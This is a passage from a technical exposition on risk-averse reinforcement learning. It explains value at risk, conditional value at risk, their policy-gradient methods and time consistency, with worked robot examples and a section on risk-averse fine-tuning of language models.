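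To act, the agent starts at the chosen level, say 5%, and takes the corresponding return in the table as its target. After each step it calculates how much of the target remains and moves to the lowest risk level at which the return for the next state is at least that amount. The level falls after a lucky start, so the agent acts more cautiously, and rises after an unlucky one, so it gambles more.

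If no level in the table is high enough, the agent cannot reach the target. The algorithm then uses the highest level, a choice Hau and colleagues call arbitrary, and the agent aims for something close to its best possible outcome. This is worrying for a physical robot, because the agent does this when the episode has already gone badly. But VaR treats all returns below the target the same, so it gives no reason to choose otherwise.

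Hau and colleagues tested this way of acting on seven small problems, using a table computed from known probabilities. They ran 10,000 episodes per method and compared the 25% quantile of the return with those of five other methods, including one that maximised the mean. Their method had the best quantile on five problems and tied for best on two. The clearest gain was in a gambling problem, where its quantile was 4.78 and the next best method's was 3.14. On two inventory problems the margin was only about 1%.

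In a separate check, the learned table approached the computed one as the number of samples grew. A 25% quantile is far less extreme than a rare disaster, but Hau and colleagues report a similar pattern at levels from 5% to 95%.

### Quantile gradients and their noise

A table becomes impractical when there are too many states to list. Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023), in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, train a neural network by adjusting its parameters θ in the direction that raises the quantile. Let F be the distribution function of the return, so that F(z; θ) is the probability of a return of at most z, and let f be its density. By definition, the quantile q satisfies F(q; θ) = α whatever the parameters are. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

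$$\nabla_\theta\, q = -\,\frac{\nabla_\theta F(z;\theta)}{f(z;\theta)}\bigg|_{z=q}.$$

The density f is in the denominator, so a small f magnifies any error in the numerator. The quantile itself is also hard to estimate where f is small, because few returns land near it and a handful of extra bad episodes can move the estimate a long way. With n independent episodes, the variance of the estimated quantile is roughly α(1 − α)/(n f²), so halving the density quadruples the variance. The density is usually low far out in the tail, which is where a designer who worries about disasters will want the quantile to be.

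Fast is an extreme case, with no returns between −1,000 and 120. Suppose an engineer estimates its VaR at the 1% level from batches of 100 episodes. About 26% of batches will contain two or more accidents and give an estimate of −1,000, and the rest will give 120.

Jiang and colleagues avoid dividing by the density. Since f is positive, it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, so they drop it and follow the numerator alone. Their algorithm, Quantile-Based Policy Optimization (QPO), updates the running estimate q quickly and the policy slowly, much as Tamar and colleagues did for variance. The policy update is

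$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - c\,\mathbf{1}\{R \le q\}\,g,$$

where c is a small step size and g is again the direction that makes the actions of that episode more likely. The update makes the actions of bad episodes less likely, by an amount that doesn't depend on how bad they were.

Dropping the density removes one source of noise, but estimating q from samples still adds some. Jiang and colleagues' convergence theorem implies that the variance of their running estimate grows in proportion to 1/f as the density f falls. Their theory also assumes a smooth distribution of returns, which a robot with rare accidents does not have.

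Another drawback is that few episodes change the policy, only about 1 in 100 at α = 1%. Luo and Delage prefer updates based on the recursion of Hau and colleagues because these can use every episode. Jiang and colleagues address this inefficiency with a second version, QPPO, which updates the policy many times per episode and borrows several techniques from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for maximising the mean.

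They compared QPPO with PPO on the task of restocking a single warehouse under three patterns of customer demand. Profits over 1,000 test runs were:

| Demand | 10% quantile, PPO | 10% quantile, QPPO | Mean, PPO | Mean, QPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 105.93 | 109.45 | 131.55 | 130.81 |
| Random with sudden jumps | 136.71 | 155.28 | 166.44 | 165.50 |
| Periodic | 142.40 | 148.56 | 160.49 | 158.81 |

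QPPO lowered the mean by about 1% or less in each case, but raised the 10% quantile by 3% to 4% under uniform and periodic demand and by 14% when demand could jump. Its orders were also steadier from one period to the next, which would make them easier to carry out.

These are good terms, but the table leaves out the average profit in the worst 10% of runs, so we can't tell whether the change that produced the gain also made the extreme tail worse. The conditions also suit the method, because the profits have a fairly smooth distribution and 10% is a moderate level.

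In a harder version with several linked warehouses, QPPO achieved a better quantile and a better mean than PPO. PPO's performance declined late in training, so part of the advantage may reflect problems with PPO's training rather than a benefit of optimising a quantile. Jiang and colleagues also tried a portfolio task, where PPO learned to invest everything in the asset with the highest expected return and QPPO learned to hedge. However, the simulated asset returns were normally distributed in each period, so a variance penalty could probably have found much the same hedge.

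### When VaR is the right objective

VaR exists even when the mean does not. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that the integral for its mean does not converge. The standard Cauchy distribution has a VaR of about −6.3 at the 5% level, but the average of the outcomes below that point is minus infinity. An agent facing returns like these cannot maximise the mean or CVaR, but it can maximise a quantile.

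Extreme samples also have less effect on VaR. Suppose a log of 100 Fast deliveries contains one accident, and a clerk enters it as −100,000 instead of −1,000. The mean falls from 108.8 to −881.2, but the VaR at the 5% level stays at 120. Banking regulators kept VaR for some purposes after adopting CVaR for others, partly because VaR is easier to check against later data.

*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* points out that VaR uses only the order of outcomes. Multiplying all rewards by ten, which reversed the choice between Fast and Steady under a variance penalty, does not change the choice under VaR. To use VaR, a doctor can therefore rank full recovery above partial recovery and partial recovery above death without deciding how many partial recoveries would make up for one death. As before, the drawback is that VaR does not take into account how much worse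 death is than partial recovery.

VaR is therefore most defensible when falling short by a little is as bad as falling short by a lot. For example, a vaccine shipment that gets too warm is worthless whether it goes one degree over the limit or ten. But a designer who knows the threshold in advance should usually minimise the chance of missing it instead of optimising VaR. If a delivery earns its fee only when the return is at least 110, Fast misses the fee 1% of the time and Reckless misses it 4% of the time, so Fast is better, but VaR at the 5% level still ranks Reckless first.

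Optimising VaR suits the opposite situation, where the percentage is fixed and the threshold is open. *Quantile Markov Decision Process* describes a doctor who wants the drug regime that maximises the health improvement a cautious patient has a 90% chance of reaching. Amazon has similarly tuned its cloud services to the 99.9% quantile, which amounts to finding the best level of service it can offer on all but one request in a thousand.

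## Optimising conditional value at risk

Unlike VaR, CVaR depends on how bad the worst episodes are, so an agent that maximises it at α = 5% will choose Steady over Fast. If an accident returned −10,000 instead of −1,000, Fast's CVaR would fall from −104 to −1,904. Reckless, which has the highest VaR of the three policies, has a CVaR of −7,975.

### Three ways to calculate it

The definition gives the most direct calculation. Fast's worst 5% of episodes consist of the accidents, which make up 1% of all episodes, and another 4% that return 120. Their average is

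$$\frac{0.01 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.04 \times 120}{0.05} = -104.$$

Many papers write CVaR as the mean of the returns at or below VaR, E[R | R ≤ VaR]. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) restricts this formula to continuous returns. The formula gives the wrong value for Fast, whose returns are not continuous. Fast's VaR is 120 and none of its returns exceed 120, so the formula averages all of them and gives 108.8, the ordinary mean, which would lead an engineer to deploy Fast.

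Rockafellar and Uryasev's method uses a different expression, which needs no sorting of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_s \Big\{ s - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(s - R)^+\big] \Big\},$$

where (s − R)⁺ is the shortfall below the threshold s, or zero if there is none. Raising s by 1 adds 1 to the expression and subtracts P(R < s)/α from it, so it pays to keep raising s until the probability of a return below s reaches α. The best threshold is therefore VaR. For Fast it is 120. Only accidents fall short of 120, by 1,120 each, and the expression equals 120 − 0.01 × 1,120 / 0.05 = −104. A threshold of 0 gives −200 and a threshold of 130 gives −294, both lower, as they should be.

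In the third calculation, an imaginary adversary changes the odds to make the mean return as low as possible. The adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. At α = 5% the limit is 20, so the adversary raises the accident rate from 1% to 20% and lowers the rate of ordinary episodes to 80%. The mean is then 0.2 × (−1,000) + 0.8 × 120 = −104.

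At α = 100%, the adversary cannot change the probabilities, and CVaR equals the mean. As α approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcome. Varying α therefore moves CVaR across the whole range between the two extremes that Wang and Chapman describe.

### Protection against a wrong model

The adversary calculation connects risk to uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proved that this connection holds for whole episodes in a Markov decision process. The adversary can multiply the transition probabilities at every step by factors whose product along any path through the episode is at most 1/α. For a fixed policy, the lowest mean return the adversary can cause equals the policy's CVaR at level α.

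A CVaR of −104 at the 5% level therefore also guarantees that Fast's mean return will be at least −104 in any environment where no course of events is more than 20 times as likely as the designer's model implies. If the designer estimates an accident rate of 1%, the guarantee covers true rates up to 20%.

The limit on the product prevents the adversary from forcing the worst outcome at every step. Suppose an accident requires the robot to miss a pedestrian and then to brake late, and the designer estimates the probability of each at 10%. At α = 5%, the adversary can raise one to 40% and the other to 50%, because 4 × 5 = 20, which is the limit. It cannot make both certain, because that would take a product of 100. Chow and colleagues contrast this with an adversary whose limit resets at each step, which leads to much more conservative policies.

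A designer should check that this is the kind of robustness they need. The adversary multiplies probabilities, so an event with probability zero in the model keeps probability zero. If the designer left icy pavements out of the model because they never thought of them, a low α does not protect against them. The budget also applies equally to probabilities the designer knows well and probabilities they guessed.

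However, the guarantee is useful for choosing α. Fast breaks even with Steady at an accident rate of about 1.8%. Someone who suspects that the true rate could be double the estimate needs a multiplier of 2, or α = 50%, and at that level Fast's CVaR is already down to 97.6. Setting α = 5% protects against a true rate of up to 20 times the estimate.

### The coherence axioms outside finance

Let ρ(R) be the score that a measure gives to a return R, with higher scores better. The four coherence axioms of Artzner and colleagues are then:

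- Monotonicity: if R₁ is at least R₂ whatever happens, then ρ(R₁) ≥ ρ(R₂).
- Translation equivariance: adding a fixed amount c to every return adds c to the score, so ρ(R + c) = ρ(R) + c.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every return by k > 0 multiplies the score by k, so ρ(kR) = kρ(R).
- Subadditivity: for returns, ρ(R₁ + R₂) ≥ ρ(R₁) + ρ(R₂). (For costs the inequality points the other way, which explains the name.)

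| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation equivariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variance penalty | No | Yes | No | No |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| VaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

How much each axiom matters outside finance depends on the task. Monotonicity is hard to dispute, since an agent whose risk measure lacks it may throw reward away. Translation equivariance means a flat fee of 50 per delivery cannot change which policy is best. Positive homogeneity means changing the units of reward cannot change the best policy either, as it could with the variance penalty.

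Positive homogeneity is also the easiest axiom to dispute. A firm with reserves of 5,000 survives a loss of 1,000 but goes bankrupt after a loss of 10,000, so the larger loss is more than ten times as bad. A designer working for such a firm should either account for bankruptcy in the reward or use a measure that violates the axiom, such as exponential utility.

Subadditivity matters when somebody approves parts of a system one at a time. Take the two Fast robots again, at α = 1.5%, where each passed a VaR test that the pair failed badly. The CVaR of a single robot is 120 − 0.01 × 1,120 / 0.015, or about −627. For the pair, the worst 1.5% of outcomes consist of the 0.01% with two accidents and another 1.49% with one:

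$$\frac{0.0001 \times (-2{,}000) + 0.0149 \times (-880)}{0.015} \approx -887.$$

The two small robots' separate scores add up to −1,253, so the pair is less risky than that sum indicates. The single robot with twice the load ranked above the pair under VaR, but its CVaR is also −1,253, so it ranks below the pair under CVaR.

This always works because an adversary who faces the pair must choose one set of odds for both robots. If the adversary faced each robot separately, it could choose the worst odds for that robot, which would do at least as much damage in total. So if each of ten robots has a CVaR of at least 50, the fleet has a CVaR of at least 500, whether or not their accidents are independent.

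This is useful only if the total harm is the sum of the separate harms. One of Wang and Chapman's examples is a network of storm drains with automatic valves, where the aim is to minimise the average volume of water discharged into a combined sewer in the worst 1% of cases. Volumes from two districts add up, so a city can assess the districts separately and get a safe bound for the total. But two drugs that are each tolerable may be dangerous together, and in that case the sum of their separate harms is the wrong quantity to assess, whichever risk measure the designer uses.

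### What CVaR leaves out

CVaR depends only on the tail. At α = 5%, Variable has a CVaR of 100, the same as Steady, although it returns 140 half the time. A policy that returned 100 in 5% of episodes and a million in the rest would also have a CVaR of 100. Maximising CVaR therefore gives an agent no incentive to collect the extra reward.

For the same reason, pure CVaR can be too cautious. For any α of at least 1%, Fast's CVaR is 120 − 11.2/α, so Fast beats Steady only when α is above 56%. At that α, CVaR multiplies the 1% accident rate by 1/0.56, which gives the break-even rate of 1.8%. To choose Fast, an operator willing to accept some accidents for a higher mean would have to average over more than half of all episodes, which is too many to call a tail.

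CVaR can also be less cautious than it sounds. At α = 5%, it multiplies the accident rate by 20. If accidents happened in fewer than 1 in 1,120 episodes, the multiplied rate would still be below the break-even rate, and an agent that maximises CVaR would choose Fast. A designer worried about a one-in-a-million event needs a far smaller α or a far larger penalty.

A common remedy for excess caution is to mix the two objectives:

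$$(1 - w)\,E[R] + w\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R), \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

With α = 5%, Steady beats Fast once w exceeds about 0.041. At that weight, the agent behaves as though the probability of an accident were (1 − w) × 1% + w × 20%, or about 1.8%. Unlike a pure CVaR at 56%, the mix still gives every good outcome nearly its full weight, so Variable scores about 119. Both parts of the mix are in units of reward, so w has no units, unlike λ, and rescaling the rewards does not affect the choice. The mix is also coherent, because a weighted average of two coherent measures satisfies the same four axioms.

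Mixes also appear in work on systems that run continuously, without episodes to average over. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the CVaR of the cost in a single period once the system has settled down, and extend their method to a mix with the mean cost. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, the method came closer to the best CVaR on average than an earlier algorithm did. Their measure is the same whether ten bad days are spread over a year or come in a row, though the difference matters a great deal for energy storage.

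### The CVaR policy gradient

An agent can learn to maximise CVaR by a method much like the ones for variance and VaR. Mead and colleagues trace the standard version to work by Tamar and colleagues in 2015. Each update has four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record their returns R₁, …, R_N.
2. Find the α-quantile of these returns, q̂. With 100 episodes and α = 5%, this is the fifth-lowest return.
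3. Discard every episode with a return above q̂.
4. Move the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\, g_i,$$

where gᵢ is, as before, the direction that makes the actions of episode i more likely. Since Rᵢ − q̂ is negative or zero, the update makes the actions of bad episodes less likely. The size of the change is proportional to the shortfall, unlike in Jiang and colleagues' update for VaR.

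The formula follows from the threshold expression. With s held fixed, the gradient of −E[(s − R)⁺]/α is the average of (R − s)g/α over episodes with R ≤ s. The threshold changes with the policy, but because it maximises the expression, a small change in s has no first-order effect on the value. We can therefore treat s as a constant and set it to q̂.

One of the method's three failures in practice is that it wastes data, as Jiang and colleagues' update does. At α = 5%, it learns from only five of the 100 episodes in a batch.

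The gradient also vanishes when all the returns in the tail are equal. Suppose a half-trained robot has accidents in 10% of episodes and gets a return of 120 in the rest. About 98% of batches of 100 will contain at least five accidents. In these batches the fifth-lowest return is −1,000, so q̂ is also −1,000 and every shortfall is zero. The policy then does not change, even though the batch contains accidents. With Fast's accident rate of 1%, the gradient vanishes whenever a batch contains no accidents, because the tail then consists entirely of equal accident-free returns.

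Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) call the remaining failure "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. Early in training, some episodes go well because the agent happened to try a better action. The agent should imitate these episodes, but the method discards them because their returns are above q̂.

### Starting with the mean and oversampling danger

Greenberg and colleagues proposed remedies for both the blindness to successful episodes and the waste of data. To address the blindness, they start training at a level of α′ = 100%, which is ordinary maximisation of the mean, and gradually lower α′ to the target. The agent first uses all of its episodes to learn how to succeed, and only later concentrates on the worst ones. To reduce the waste, their algorithm learns which conditions tend to produce bad episodes and samples those conditions more often. In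 a driving simulator, for example, it could generate more rain.

Both parts have drawbacks. Luo and Delage point out that oversampling requires at least partial control over the environment's randomness, which may be possible in a simulator but not on a real street. Mead and colleagues object that an agent trained on the mean first may get stuck at the best policy for the mean when the best policy for CVaR is far from it.

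The delivery robot shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent picks Fast at random in a fraction p of episodes and Steady in the rest. As p rises from 0 to 96%, CVaR at the 5% level falls from 100 to about −111. Between 96% and 100% it rises again, to −104, because Steady's returns of 100 are now rare enough to all fall in the worst 5%, and replacing them with Fast's usual 120 raises the average of that tail. An agent that begins by maximising the mean learns to pick Fast nearly always. Small steps that increase CVaR then lead it to Fast, even though Steady's CVaR is 204 higher. Any method that follows the gradient of CVaR can get stuck at Fast if it starts in this range, and maximising the mean first puts it there.

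Two approaches from 2024 keep the ordinary gradient but change the policy or the rewards it is computed from. Luo and colleagues build the policy as a mixture of a component that maximises the mean and an adjustable component that learns caution. According to Luo and Delage, this works mainly when the cautious and ordinary policies agree in most states. Kim and Min train a predictor of whether an episode will end in the tail and multiply each reward by the predicted probability, so every episode contributes to the gradient.

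### Capping returns instead of discarding episodes

Mead and colleagues keep all the episodes but cap each return at C. The agent then maximises the mean capped return, E[min(R, C)], with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. They proved that if C is the VaR of the policy with the highest CVaR, any policy that maximises the mean capped return also maximises CVaR.

For a fixed threshold s, the policy that maximises the threshold expression is the one with the highest E[min(R, s)], because the shortfall (s − R)⁺ equals s − min(R, s). If s is the VaR of the policy with the highest CVaR, the expression equals that policy's CVaR. Any policy that gives the expression at least as high a value at this s must have at least as high a CVaR, because a policy's CVaR is the maximum of the expression over all thresholds. Maximising E[min(R, s)] at this s therefore maximises CVaR.

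For the robot at α = 5%, the best policy for CVaR is Steady and the correct cap is 100. With that cap, Fast has a capped mean of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, which is below Steady's 100. With a cap of 120, Fast's capped mean would be 108.8, which is higher than Steady's.

The step from discarding to capping is smaller than it sounds. The weight that the CVaR policy gradient gives an episode, R − q̂ if R is below q̂ and zero otherwise, is the same as min(R, q̂) − q̂. Subtracting a constant from every return does not alter a policy gradient on average, so a cap at q̂ gives the same expected direction as before. The benefits must come from elsewhere, and there seem to be three sources:

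- PPO compares each capped return with what the agent expected. An episode at the cap counts as better than average, so its actions become more likely instead of having no effect.
- The cap creates a separate reward for each step. If the robot earns 60, 50 and 30 under a cap of 100, the capped running totals are 60, 100 and 100, so the adjusted rewards are 60, 40 and 0. The agent can then tell which step earned the credit.
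- The cap can stay above the current quantile, so a flat tail need not stop learning.

The half-trained robot from earlier has accidents in 10% of its episodes. With a cap of 100, its mean capped return is −10. Ordinary episodes are 110 above that mean and accidents are 990 below it, so all 100 episodes in a batch now affect the policy.

Nobody knows the correct cap in advance. Mead and colleagues start from a low value and, after each batch, move C a small step towards the quantile of the current returns. By itself, this would let the cap fall to −1,000 for the half-trained robot, and the gradient would vanish again, so they add a minimum. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, because it cannot exceed the best policy's CVaR, which cannot exceed the best policy's VaR. A policy that does nothing is often good enough for this purpose. They suggest setting the minimum slightly above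 its score, which risks making it too high.

One of their tests is a betting game where a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest mean, about 268 tokens, but leaves the player with nothing 74% of the time. Betting nothing guarantees 16 tokens, which provides the minimum cap. Other tests involve a maze with a guarded short cut and a car choosing among road types. Mead and colleagues report that capping consistently improved on the baselines. They measured progress by the number of steps in the environment, which is the right measure because the method is meant to waste less data.

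### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. They train on a mix of two quantities,

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) + \omega\, E_{\beta}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(R)\big],$$

where β is a random level, uniform between 0 and α. The two are equal, so the mix has the same value as CVaR for every ω. The reason for writing it this way is that an agent can estimate the gradients differently. The CVaR part uses the standard formula, and the VaR part uses a recursion like that of Hau and colleagues, which learns from every step of every episode.

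For each episode, the algorithm draws a level, say 3%, and adjusts it from step to step as Hau and colleagues' agent does. It scores each action as the current level minus the share of predicted returns after the action that fall short of the return the agent was aiming for. If 10% fall short at a level of 3%, the score is −7%, and the action becomes less likely. If none do, the score is 3%, and the action becomes more likely. The agent can therefore learn from a successful episode even when its return is far above the tail.

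Luo and Delage compared the method with the others on three tasks, using batches of 20 episodes. In a maze with α = 10%, the short path passes through a cell with a noisy reward. The other two tasks, with α = 20%, are to land a spacecraft, with noise on the right half of the ground, and to balance a pole on a cart, with noise on one side of the track. The results over ten training runs were:

| Method | Maze | Lander | Pole |
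|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | Learned no reasonable policy | Learned slowly | Avoided the noise but learned slowly |
| Predicted tail probability (Kim and Min) | Improved, then failed | Learned no reasonable policy | High return, did not avoid the noise reliably |
| Policy mixture (Luo and colleagues) | Not tested | Slightly better than the standard gradient | Faster than the standard gradient, slower than the rest |
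| Return capping | High return, took the safe path in only some runs | High return, did not avoid the noise reliably | High return, did not avoid the noise reliably |
| Quantile gradients | Took the safe path reliably | High return, nearly always landed on the safe side | High return, avoided the noise |

Luo and Delage could calculate the correct cap for the maze and used it for return capping, so a wrong cap cannot explain why some runs took the short path.

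The comparison puts the standard gradient at a disadvantage, because at α = 10% it learns from two episodes per batch. The noise is also normally distributed with mean zero. In the maze its standard deviation is 30, so a single visit lowers the average of the worst 10% by about 53, and the agent meets bad outcomes constantly. A robot that has an accident once in 100 deliveries gets far less information about bad outcomes. Quantile gradients make better use of the episodes an agent has seen, but they add no information about accidents that haven't happened yet. There is also still no proof that the VaR part converges from an arbitrary starting point. Luo and Delage address this by shrinking ω to zero during training, so the method becomes the standard gradient by the end.

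### Fine-tuning language models

CVaR has also become an objective for training language models. Developers commonly adjust a trained model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes responses to prompts, a separate reward model trained on people's preferences scores them, and the language model learns to write responses with higher scores. Each response is an episode, and its return is the score, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The standard objective is the mean return, so many pleasant responses can offset a vicious one.

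Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, replaced the mean with CVaR in the fine-tuning objective. They rejected a limit on average toxicity because harmless responses can offset toxic ones in an average. Their algorithm ranks sampled responses by reward and updates the model on the worst ones. It introduces this focus gradually, a method taken from Greenberg and colleagues, so that the model learns to write good responses as well as harmless ones. They report that their models responded more cautiously to toxic prompts and performed better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts.

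Each model trained this way has one fixed α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that a medical adviser and a creative-writing assistant need different values of α, and train a single model that takes α as an input. They pair each training prompt with a randomly chosen α. A small second network, trained together with the language model, predicts the threshold s in Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression for that prompt and α. The language model combines five sets of small parameter changes in proportions that depend on α. For a model with 70 million parameters, this added 1% to the size and 8% to the training time.

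They trained at levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested at the levels in between. On a task that scores how harmless responses are, the CVaR of the score at each test level was:

| Training | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, instructions in the prompt only | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method at α = 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
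| Chaudhary and colleagues' method at α = 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| A separate model for each test level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single model with an adjustable risk level nearly matches the separate ones, but the results also suggest that the adjustment may be unnecessary. The model trained at α = 10% is within 0.1 of the best result at every level, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.2 across five training runs. A developer could therefore train only at 10% and lose almost nothing on this task. Training close to the mean did much more harm. The model trained at 90% scored 3 points lower in the worst fifth of responses, and on a separate toxicity task its average toxicity in that fifth was 0.29, compared with 0.11 for the model trained at 10%.

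Conditioning the model on the risk level was more clearly useful in a third task, completing film reviews with positive sentiment. At the 80% level, the model trained at 10% scored 0.79 and the risk-conditioned model scored 0.90, although the spread between runs was about 0.2.

Much of the evidence comes from reward models, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect stand-ins for human judgement. They also used another language model to judge the safety of the responses. It preferred the risk-conditioned model to the best of the five fixed-level models on the harmlessness task, but preferred the separate models by up to 56% to 44%. The main experiments used a very small language model, and further tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters.

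Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR for each prompt separately and then take the mean over prompts. This protects against a bad response to a prompt that usually gets good ones, but not against a prompt that always gets bad ones. Suppose 1% of prompts always lead to a return of −1,000 and the rest always lead to 120. Because returns don't vary within a prompt, each prompt's CVaR equals its return, and the mean over prompts is 108.8 at every α. CVaR over all responses together would be −104 at the 5% level. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model misbehave, CVaR over all responses seems closer to what a developer wants to know.

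The levels in these experiments are also far from those needed to focus on rare disasters. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that a failure with a probability of one in a million matters when a model answers billions of queries. Training can directly lower the probability of a bad response only if the model produces it, which happens less often as the model improves. CVaR methods have the same problem, since they select the worst of the responses the model produced.

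Their alternative, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce the responses that the first one should avoid. The second model is trained to produce responses in proportion to their current probability under the first model times e^(−βr), where r is the reward and a larger β favours worse responses. The first model learns from its own responses as usual, and also learns to make the second model's responses less likely. In effect, the second model acts as the adversary, making bad outcomes frequent enough to learn from.

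Zhao and colleagues first had the model complete a single prompt with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), so that they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary training lowered this probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept lowering it with almost the same average reward. The researchers then used models of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters with 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the rate of very bad responses, including when they measured the bad responses by CVaR. It achieved this with half as many updates to the main model, because half of the samples went to the second model.

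The gain may depend on how far training has gone. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, there was more left to learn, and ordinary training with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. Zhao and colleagues also warn that if the original model rarely gives bad responses, the second model may have too little to learn from. The second model is also deliberately trained to be harmful, so a developer would have to keep it from leaking.

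## Keeping a risk-averse plan consistent over time

A policy that maximises CVaR over whole episodes can require an action that looks reckless once part of the episode has passed. An agent that recalculates CVaR at that point will abandon its plan, which never happens when maximising the mean, and may end up worse off than if it had chosen a more modest plan from the start.

### Why the mean causes no conflict

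Under Bellman's principle of optimality, if a policy is optimal from the start, the rest of it is also optimal from any state it leads to. A planner that works backwards relies on this because it decides the last step first and never revises that decision.

The mean satisfies the principle because an average of averages is the overall average. If the first step pays r and leads to state s with probability p_s, and R′ is the reward still to come, then

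$$E[R] = r + \sum_s p_s\,E[R' \mid s].$$

Actions after the first step cannot change the weights p_s. Raising the mean from one state s by 1 therefore raises the mean from the start by p_s, and the reward already earned adds the same amount to every option. So an agent that reaches s can ignore how it got there and maximise the mean from s onwards.

*Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) explains that variance lacks this property because of the squared mean, which also makes variance hard to plan for. CVaR also lacks it, for a related reason. A state's outcomes count only if they belong to the worst fraction α of all episodes, and whether they do depends on what happens in the other states.

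### A plan the agent will not carry out

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 10%. An agent that goes right at its first choice gets a return of 2 with probability 90%, and otherwise faces a second choice. Going right again there returns 0 for certain, while going left returns 1 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%.

| Second choice | CVaR calculated at the start | CVaR calculated on arrival |
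|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.7 | −2 |

At the start, the worst 10% of episodes are exactly those that reach the second choice, so CVaR averages over all the outcomes of that choice. For left, the average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Once the agent reaches the second choice, CVaR at the same 10% level covers only the worst tenth of the outcomes still possible, which for left is the −2. The agent therefore goes right, although it had planned to go left.

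Changing plans partway through can leave the agent worse off. Suppose it could take a guaranteed 0.5 at the first choice but declines because its plan has a CVaR of 0.7. If it then departs from that plan at the second choice, the policy it has actually followed has a CVaR of 0.

### Three agents with the same α

Gagne and Dayan compare three ways of applying CVaR over time:

- **Risk fixed at the start.** The agent maximises the CVaR of the whole episode's return and keeps to the plan. This is static risk, the kind in the previous section. Gagne and Dayan call it "precommitted".
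- **Risk reset at each step.** In every state, the agent calculates the CVaR of the remaining return with the original α. Gagne and Dayan call this "fixed", because α never changes. It produces the broken plan above.
- **Nested risk.** The agent calculates CVaR at the last step, treats the result as a certain return, and works backwards:

$$r_0 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(r_1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r_2 + \dots)\big).$$

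In the example, the nested agent values the second choice at 0 and plans from the start to go right at that point. Its plan is consistent because the value of each state depends only on what can follow it.

But nested risk takes the worst cases of the worst cases, which can make the agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend the example with a chain of further misfortunes after the second choice, each with a 10% chance, that ends in a return of −5. An agent that goes right at the first choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting that return. At each link of the chain, however, the bad branch makes up the entire worst 10%, so the −5 passes back to the start. The nested agent therefore prefers to go left at the first choice, for a certain −4. The −5 barely affects the other two agents.

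Nested CVaR corresponds to the adversary whose limit resets at every step. In the earlier example, an accident required the robot to fail to detect a pedestrian and then brake late, each with a 10% chance. At α = 5%, this adversary can make both failures certain, so Fast has a nested CVaR of −1,000, compared with a static CVaR of −104. If the designer models the accident as a single event with a 1% chance, the nested CVaR is also −104. The nested score therefore depends on how the designer divides the episode into steps, even though this doesn't change how dangerous the robot is.

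A gridworld, a simulated board of squares, separates the three agents more clearly. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves left or right. Leaving on the right returns 3, leaving on the left returns −2, and falling off the bottom into lava returns −15. Each move may slip and take the agent down a row instead, and a move to the right is twice as likely to slip as a move to the left. At α = 18%, the agents behave as follows:

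| Agent | In the top row | After slipping to a lower row |
|---|---|---|
| Risk fixed at the start | Heads for the goal on the right | Still heads for the goal, even next to the lava |
| Risk reset at each step | Heads for the goal | Turns back and quits on the left |
| Nested risk | Quits at once | Quits |

The first agent would also quit if it *started* next to the lava with α = 18%. It keeps going because the slips have made this episode one of the worst, as judged from the original start. Most of the remaining possible outcomes now count towards the original CVaR, so the agent's remaining risk level has risen towards 100%, where CVaR equals the mean.

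This is milder than the gambling of the earlier VaR agent, which could end up aiming for its best possible outcome. At worst, the CVaR agent ends up maximising the mean, which still gives full weight to a fall into the lava.

The choice of agent matters less when α is much higher or lower, because the three policies become more alike. They coincide at the extremes because the objective there is either the mean or the worst outcome, and both are consistent over time.

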